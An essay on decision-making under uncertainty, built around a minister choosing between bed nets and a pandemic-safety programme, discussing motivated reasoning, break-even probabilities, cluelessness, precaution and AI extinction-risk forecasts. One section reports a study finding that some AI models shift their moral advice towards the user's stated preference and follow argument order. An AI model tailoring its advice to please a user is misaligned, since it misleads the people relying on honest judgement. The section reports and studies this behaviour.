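The minister has to choose a programme before anyone can show her which adviser is right about the pandemic. She also has to allow for the advisers' values. An adviser who cares strongly about the outcome may settle on the factual estimate that supports their preference without noticing, and no result will correct the mistake.

### Moral views and factual beliefs

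People who think the death penalty is wrong in itself tend to think it does little to prevent crime, while those who think it is right tend to think it deters crime. Whether it is right and whether it deters are separate questions, since a wrong punishment could still deter murderers, but few people seem to hold such a mixed view.

*Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, describes experiments that Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto published in 2013. In a survey, Liu and Ditto asked people how right or wrong four policies were regardless of their consequences, then asked about each policy's costs and benefits. The policies were capital punishment, harsh interrogation, embryonic stem cell research and condom education in high schools. For all four, the more immoral people thought a policy was in itself, the fewer benefits and the greater costs they expected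 from it. According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, the 1,567 participants were visitors to a website about moral psychology, so they may not be typical.

The pattern also appeared in an invented case about pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing several people. Participants who thought pushing him was wrong in itself also thought that his body was less likely to stop the trolley and that he would suffer more pain.

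The survey can't show which belief came first, because people may call a policy immoral after concluding that it does no good. Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment in which people gave their views on capital punishment before and after reading an essay. One version argued that the death penalty is inherently right and the other that it is inherently wrong, and neither mentioned deterrence or wrongful convictions. The essays changed both readers' moral views and their factual beliefs. People who moved towards thinking the death penalty wrong also came to think that it prevented less crime and was more likely to kill innocent people.

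Barron, Becker and Huck's *Motivated Political Reasoning* also found that values influence factual beliefs, in an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,500 Americans. The effect depended on participants' existing political leanings. Participants did not distort their beliefs when they had a financial incentive to do so. This suggests that the minister could learn more by asking about her advisers' moral commitments than by asking who pays them.

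Experts also tend to resist counterfactuals that threaten their theories. In the 1990s Philip Tetlock asked specialists in world politics how history might have gone differently, for example whether the First World War would have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had not been assassinated. Someone whose theory makes the war inevitable can defend it in three ways: by denying that the assassination could have failed, by denying that its failure would have kept the peace that summer, or by arguing that another crisis would soon have started the war anyway. Experts committed to a theory used all three defences more than others did when a counterfactual threatened it. They most often argued that the change would have made little difference in the long run.

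That could be reasonable, since some experts may have adopted the theory because they already found such counterfactuals implausible. But the tendency was strongest among experts who scored high on a measure of the desire for simple, definite answers. Tetlock also asked experts to imagine that researchers had found evidence in Soviet archives about what might have happened under different leaders. Experts found more fault with the researchers' methods when the imagined discovery contradicted their own views.

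Despite these results, an evaluator can check the evidence for some historical counterfactuals, even though nobody can observe the alternative history. *Tetlock and Counter-factual History* argues that there is strong evidence that if Lenin had died in early 1917, his followers would not have violently overthrown the Kerensky government. Another radical party might have attempted a coup instead, but the essay's author, who has studied the period for decades, knows of none that seriously considered one.

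### What an AI adviser does with the user's view

An adviser may also adopt the values of the person asking. Tennant, Henke and colleagues tested this in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (June 2026), using 48,000 simulated conversations about 200 moral dilemmas with GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two versions of Gemini. In some conversations, the simulated user said early on whether they thought they should take a certain action. Another model then rated the final advice from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do).

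GPT and the two Gemini models moved towards the user's view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale, while Claude showed no significant shift. But in individual cases the shift was as large as 1.5 points, enough to flip a recommendation. Reversing the order of the arguments also switched the models between recommending and opposing the action in 13% to 22% of cases, and they tended to favour whichever argument came last.

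The study measured moral judgements, not factual premises, so it doesn't show that a model would lower its estimate of the pandemic risk for a minister who prefers nets. The experiments on people suggest this is worth checking. The minister could ask for the probability in three separate conversations, stating no preference in the first, a preference for nets in the second and a preference for the other programme in the third, and then compare the answers.

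### The minister's break-even probability

Another safeguard is to work out which probability would change the recommendation before anyone estimates it. Let p be the yearly chance of the pandemic. The laboratory programme cuts that chance by a tenth in each of ten years, so the total reduction is 10 × 0.1 × p, which is simply p. If the pandemic would kill 10 million people, the programme saves 10,000,000 × p lives on average. The nets save 1,000 if nobody else would have bought them. The two are equal when

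p = 1,000 / 10,000,000 = 1 in 10,000.

The advisers' estimates, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, fall on either side of this figure, so they recommend opposite programmes.

If there is a chance q that the foreign charity would have bought the nets anyway, the minister's purchase saves 1,000 × (1 − q) lives on average, and the break-even probability falls to (1 − q) / 10,000.

| Chance that the charity would buy the nets | Lives saved by the minister's purchase | Break-even yearly chance of the pandemic |
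|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 500 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 90% | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 95% | 50 | 1 in 200,000 |

At 95%, both advisers should recommend the laboratories, even though their estimates of the pandemic's probability still differ by a factor of 100. The minister could therefore resolve the practical disagreement by learning more about the charity, which is much easier than finding out how likely a pandemic that has never happened is.

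If another government might have paid for the laboratories' safety programme, the break-even probability rises again. It returns to 1 in 10,000 if both programmes are equally likely to find another donor.

### What a threshold tells her that a verdict doesn't

"Buy the nets" tells the minister nothing about why the adviser prefers them. The adviser might expect few pandemics, think the charity unreliable or care more about people who are ill today than about people who might die later. The following advice is more useful:

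"I recommend funding the laboratories if the yearly chance of the pandemic is above 1 in 20,000, assuming you count every life equally and think the charity is as likely as not to step in. I put the chance at about 1 in 100,000, mainly because I think the two safeguards fail independently."

The minister can now replace any part of this with her own view. If she thinks the charity is almost certain to buy the nets, she can redo the calculation herself. She also knows that the adviser's estimate would have to be five times as high to change the recommendation, and that the assumption about the safeguards is the first thing to question.

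A threshold can still be misleading, because it depends on the other figures in the calculation. An adviser who favours the laboratories could assume that such pandemics kill 560 million people on average, as they would under the heaviest-tailed curve considered earlier. If the nets had no other donor, the break-even probability would then be 1 in 560,000, well below both advisers' estimates. This would be harder to do unnoticed if the advisers were asked to agree on the number of deaths, the effect of the programme and the value of a life before estimating p.

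### Acting on a best guess

The minister knows the threshold but not which side of it she is on. She could settle on a best-guess probability and choose the option with the higher expected value. If she thinks the two advisers are equally likely to be right, her estimate is the average of their figures, about 1 in 2,000, and the laboratories save 5,050 lives on average.

She needn't be nearly that confident in the more worried adviser. If w is the probability that this adviser is right and the sceptic is right otherwise, the laboratories are better when

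w × 1/1,000 + (1 − w) × 1/100,000 > 1/10,000,

which is true when w is above 1/11, or about 9%. The threshold is low because the possible mistakes differ in size. Wrongly buying nets costs 9,000 lives on average if the first adviser is right, while wrongly funding laboratories costs 900 if the sceptic is right.

The main objection is that the answer depends on a number supported by very little evidence, and the highest estimate can dominate the average. If a third adviser puts the yearly chance of the pandemic at 1 in 10, giving that adviser a weight of just 1 in 1,000 is enough to bring the average to 1 in 10,000.

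Defenders of expected value can answer that the weights have to fit the evidence. If the yearly chance were 1 in 10, fifty years would have only a 0.5% chance of passing without such a pandemic, so the record gives the minister good reason to dismiss the third adviser. This reply is much weaker against an estimate of 1 in 1,000, because it takes so long to gather enough evidence to tell that figure from 1 in 100,000. Defenders also commonly reply that the minister can't avoid the problem by refusing to choose a number. If saving lives is her only aim and no other donor would buy the nets, buying them makes sense only if she treats the yearly chance as no higher than 1 in 10,000.

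### Lenman's argument from cluelessness

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman gave a more general reason to doubt that consequences can guide action. His argument concerns all the effects of an act, most of which no adviser will ever consider. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, examines the argument and rejects one of its premises. It can be put like this:

1. Which of two acts has the better consequences depends on all their effects, until the end of time.
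2. Even trivial acts have large effects that nobody can foresee, because they change which people will later exist.
3. Those effects neither fade away nor cancel out.
4. We aren't entitled to assume that the unforeseeable effects are equally likely to favour either act.
5. So we have no idea which act has the better consequences.

Lenman used the argument against consequentialism. Greaves points out that the first premise is also a problem for other theories, because any plausible theory gives consequences some weight. Someone could avoid this problem by ignoring distant effects, but would then have to explain why people who live later count for less.

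The second premise is hard to deny, because even the few seconds it takes to help Hájek's old lady across the street can change which children people have.

G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart resisted the third premise. Moore suggested in 1903 that an act's effects probably become negligible after a while, and Smart later compared them to ripples on a pond. But a different child has different descendants, so the number of people affected grows over time. The effects also don't reliably cancel out. If an act has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of value, their total will typically be about 80 units in one direction or the other. If the act's visible benefit is one unit, it has only about a 50.4% chance of turning out better overall.

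Greaves therefore accepts that we can hardly ever know which act will turn out better. But an adviser who recommends acts by expected value can still ignore effects that are equally likely to go either way. In the example, the 10,000 effects have an average of zero, so the act's expected value is still one unit.

That reply works only if the fourth premise is false. Lenman rejected the principle of indifference, under which someone should consider two possibilities equally likely if they have no more reason to believe one than the other. The principle does lead to contradictions in its general form. If someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, the principle seems to give a 1 in 2 chance that the book is red, because it is either red or not, but also a smaller chance, because red is one of many colours.

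Greaves replies that this rules out only the unrestricted principle of indifference. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which leaving her at the kerb does, and it would be arbitrary to think one more likely than the other. Statisticians reason similarly when they begin analysing a medical trial with probabilities that favour no hypothesis. Nobody has a full account of when indifference is justified, but it seems clearly justified in the old lady's case.

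Lenman also replied that even if the unforeseeable effects balance in expectation, the foreseeable ones are an extremely weak reason for choosing. He compared this to picking a D-Day landing site to spare a dog a broken leg. But if the dog were the only known difference between two sites, sparing it would be a good reason to choose one over the other.

### When the unknown effects are not symmetrical

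Greaves thinks a different kind of cluelessness is more serious, and one of her examples is buying bed nets. Saving children from malaria affects population size, because the children may later have children themselves and because parents may change how many they have when fewer die. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Outside funding for health care may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. Together, these effects could be larger than the benefit to the children themselves.

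Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where we have reasons to expect systematic effects in both directions but no clear way to weigh them. The principle of indifference doesn't justify giving a claim exactly a 50% chance just because the arguments for and against it are inconclusive. Those arguments may not be symmetrical, as with the arguments that the world is overpopulated and that it is underpopulated.

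This could make the minister's break-even probability unclear. Suppose the nets' indirect effects could range from 2,000 lives lost to 2,000 lives saved. In the worst case the nets do more harm than good, so she should choose the laboratories however small the chance of a pandemic. In the best case the nets save 3,000 lives in total, and the break-even probability rises to about 1 in 3,300. A full comparison would also need the indirect effects of the laboratory programme.

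### Ranges of probability and the maximality rule

Some philosophers think that when evidence is this poor, a rational person should have a set of probabilities rather than a single one. The set contains every probability that the evidence leaves equally reasonable, so the minister might use the whole range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

She then needs a rule for choosing. Under the maximality rule, an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value on every probability in the set. If nobody else would buy the nets, the laboratories are better at one end of the range and worse at the other, so both are permissible. If the charity is 95% likely to buy them, the minister's purchase saves 50 lives on average and the laboratories save at least 100, so she must reject the nets. The rule can therefore exclude a clearly worse option without requiring a more precise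 probability than the advisers can give.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen used the maximality rule to question how confidently effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, rank good causes. In an abstract reproduced in Pablo (2019), *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, he argues that the indirect effects of our actions are overwhelmingly important and inscrutable. If so, the rule seems to permit many options that effective altruists consider much worse than their favourites. One example from the discussion below the post is donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children, instead of to a bed-net charity. Mogensen concludes that no compelling decision theory supports the usual rankings while taking seriously the distant future and our uncertainty about it.

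One commenter, Halstead, replied that people should have a definite probability for everything, and that the same reasoning would make it reasonable to smoke or walk blindly into traffic, since both also have unknown long-term effects. Another, Max Daniel, answered that a person's own life is far more predictable than the long-run future of the world, because it is shorter and some choices can be reversed. Someone who regrets taking a job can leave it, but someone who saves a child can do little if the child grows up to be a dictator. Daniel didn't think every choice was beyond judgement, and believed that some efforts to prevent human extinction do good on average.

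The maximality rule has a more technical problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga pressed in 2010. Suppose the minister can't narrow the chance of rain below a range of 10% to 80%. Someone offers her a bet that loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, then a second bet with those payoffs reversed. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in the range, so the rule lets her refuse the first and then the second. A defender can reply that she should choose a plan for both bets at the start, since taking both beats refusing both at every probability in the range. This reply works only if she knows what offers are coming.

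Greaves worries that calling both programmes permissible doesn't explain why the minister's choice is so troubling. If both were permissible, it seems she could simply pick one, like a donkey between two equally good piles of hay. Greaves tentatively prefers a third description, on which it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible. She also notes that choosing a career or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people manage those choices without being paralysed. The discomfort may therefore reflect how people feel about certain decisions rather than a special rule of rationality.

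### Precaution

Another approach gives extra weight to avoiding disaster. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This answers an official who wants to wait for proof, but the minister needs a more exact rule because both of her options prevent deaths.

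Several rules could count as cautious. This table uses the advisers' figures as the limits of the range and assumes that no other donor would buy the nets. Deaths include any from the pandemic over ten years and the 1,000 that occur if she doesn't buy the nets.

| What she tries to make as good as possible | Nets | Laboratories | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths if one pandemic happens anyway | 10,000,000 | 10,001,000 | Nets |
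| Lowest expected number of lives saved | 1,000 | 100 | Nets |
| Highest expected number of deaths | 100,000 | 91,000 | Laboratories |
| Largest expected loss from choosing wrongly | 9,000 | 900 | Laboratories |

The first rule favours the nets because the laboratory programme removes only a tenth of the risk. If the pandemic happens anyway, the minister will wish she had saved people from malaria. The second and third rules disagree even though they use the same range of probabilities, because the programme saves the fewest lives when the pandemic is unlikely, but the most people die when it is likely.

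The main objection to precaution is therefore that it gives no definite advice until someone says which bad result to guard against. Its defenders can reply that choosing a rule is a value judgement the minister is entitled to make. If she thinks a pandemic would do lasting damage that malaria deaths do not, she has a reason to prefer the third rule. But she would still need someone to justify the top of the range, because otherwise any imaginable disaster could decide the matter.

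### Buying information and keeping options open

Sometimes the best choice is to find out more first. The surprise drill, with its undetectable sample, is a good example because its result could change the minister's mind.

Suppose she gives the worried adviser a 1 in 11 chance of being right, so that both programmes save 1,000 lives on average. The sample is 90% likely to get past both safeguards if that adviser is right, and 10% likely if the sceptic is right. If the sample gets through, the worried adviser's chance rises to 47% and she should fund the laboratories. If the safeguards stop it, the chance falls to about 1% and she should buy the nets. Choosing after the drill saves about 1,655 lives on average, about 655 more than choosing without it.

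The same drill would not help her make this decision if she began by giving the two advisers equal chances of being right. Even if the safeguards stopped the sample, she would still give the worried adviser a 10% chance, just above the 9% needed to favour the laboratories, so she would fund them whatever the result. Information can be valuable to a decision only if some possible result would change the choice.

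Delay also puts lives at risk. If the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, each year without the laboratory programme means 1,000 more deaths on average, so a six-week wait means about 115. At 1 in 100,000, it means about one. Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would be absurd, since thousands of years could pass without one, but waiting six weeks for a drill is easy to defend if her choice depends on the result.

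She could also ask the charity's board to sign a contract to buy the nets unless she does so by Friday. If it signs, she no longer has to guess what it would have decided, and if it refuses, that is useful evidence too. Where possible, she could fund a programme in yearly stages, so that a later government can stop it if the evidence changes. But some benefits depend on long commitments. A laboratory, for example, may not train specialist staff if its funding could end next year.

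### Should governments use estimates of extinction risk?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think some probabilities are too unreliable to use in public policy. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) considers three ways a forecaster might justify an estimate of the risk that AI will cause human extinction.

Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from similar past cases, but no past case resembles the loss of control over a superintelligent AI. Astronomers have a reliable theory that lets them use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen, but nobody has an equivalent theory of technology and politics. That leaves forecasters to rely on judgement and point to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at forecasting elections is no evidence of skill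 on such a different subject, and that ordinary scores barely penalise someone who exaggerates very small risks.

One illustration compares two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the logarithmic score would need about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of identifying the better forecaster, and the Brier score would need about a trillion.

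The estimates also vary widely. Among the AI specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that such estimates are too high on average, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting.

Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument concerns legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and "experts put the risk at 3%" isn't one if the experts can't explain the figure. This matters most when a policy imposes large and unequal burdens, such as banning companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. They prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

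Defenders of forecasting reply that people will make claims about the future anyway, and that words such as "negligible" are harder to compare or criticise than numbers. Someone who says that a restriction would increase the danger is also making a forecast. Probabilities can also show how opinion changes. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February 2022 the figure was 70%, and the invasion began 13 days later. This example supports using numbers for events that are a few months away and have a clear outcome, but it does little to support a figure for extinction by 2100.

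The two sides agree on more than the essay's title suggests, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting as research or for private decisions. Finding the break-even probability, the risk above which a measure is worthwhile, also narrows the dispute. If a safety measure with few drawbacks would be worthwhile at a risk of 0.1%, every estimate in the specialists' middle range supports it, so nobody needs to decide between 0.25% and 12%. If a ban with serious drawbacks would be worthwhile only above 5%, the estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts fully apply. They could still object to the safety measure, since many of the tournament's superforecasters gave estimates close to zero and the true risk may lie outside the specialists' range.

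### Who decides how much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't leave all value judgements to others. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner thought we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

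If an adviser tells the minister that the charity "will buy the nets", the adviser has made this kind of judgement for her. Someone might say that when they are 80% sure or when they are 99% sure. On the sceptic's estimate of the pandemic risk, she should buy the nets herself unless the charity is at least 90% likely to do so. If the yearly chance of a pandemic were 1 in 20,000, a 50% chance that the charity would buy them would be enough. The adviser can't know which standard to apply without knowing the other premises of her decision.

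The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do with them. Rudner had anticipated this objection. An adviser who reports a probability of 80% must first accept that 80% is the right figure, and has therefore already decided when to stop checking. The sceptic who reports 1 in 100,000 has likewise decided that his fault tree is complete enough to use.

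Rudner makes a good point, but it doesn't make the two kinds of judgement equivalent. An adviser who reports 80% leaves the minister much more freedom than one who says "will", because the minister can compare 80% with her own threshold and ask what the adviser left out.

Rudner's argument also doesn't justify the reasoning in Liu and Ditto's experiments. The seriousness of a mistake can be a reason to demand more evidence before acting, but it doesn't change how likely the mistake is. Many people seem to reject this limit. *Morality Justifies Motivated Reasoning* finds in three studies that people treat moral considerations as legitimate grounds for beliefs that an impartial look at the evidence wouldn't support, such as that a friend is innocent of a crime. An adviser who shares this attitude may report a distorted probability and think it right to do so.

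The person advised should therefore set the standard of evidence where they can, because they know what they value and will be responsible for the choice. Many people who ask a doctor or an AI system for advice won't want to set one, and participants in the experiments on AI moral advice tended to go along with any answer that seemed sensible. The adviser then has to choose the standard, but can first ask which mistake the person would find worse, and can mention the assumption most likely to change the answer.

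The minister's position differs from a patient's because her mistakes harm other people. Some of them may die of malaria if she funds the laboratories, and others may die in a pandemic if she doesn't. If she publishes the break-even probability along with her decision, they can challenge the values and estimates behind it.
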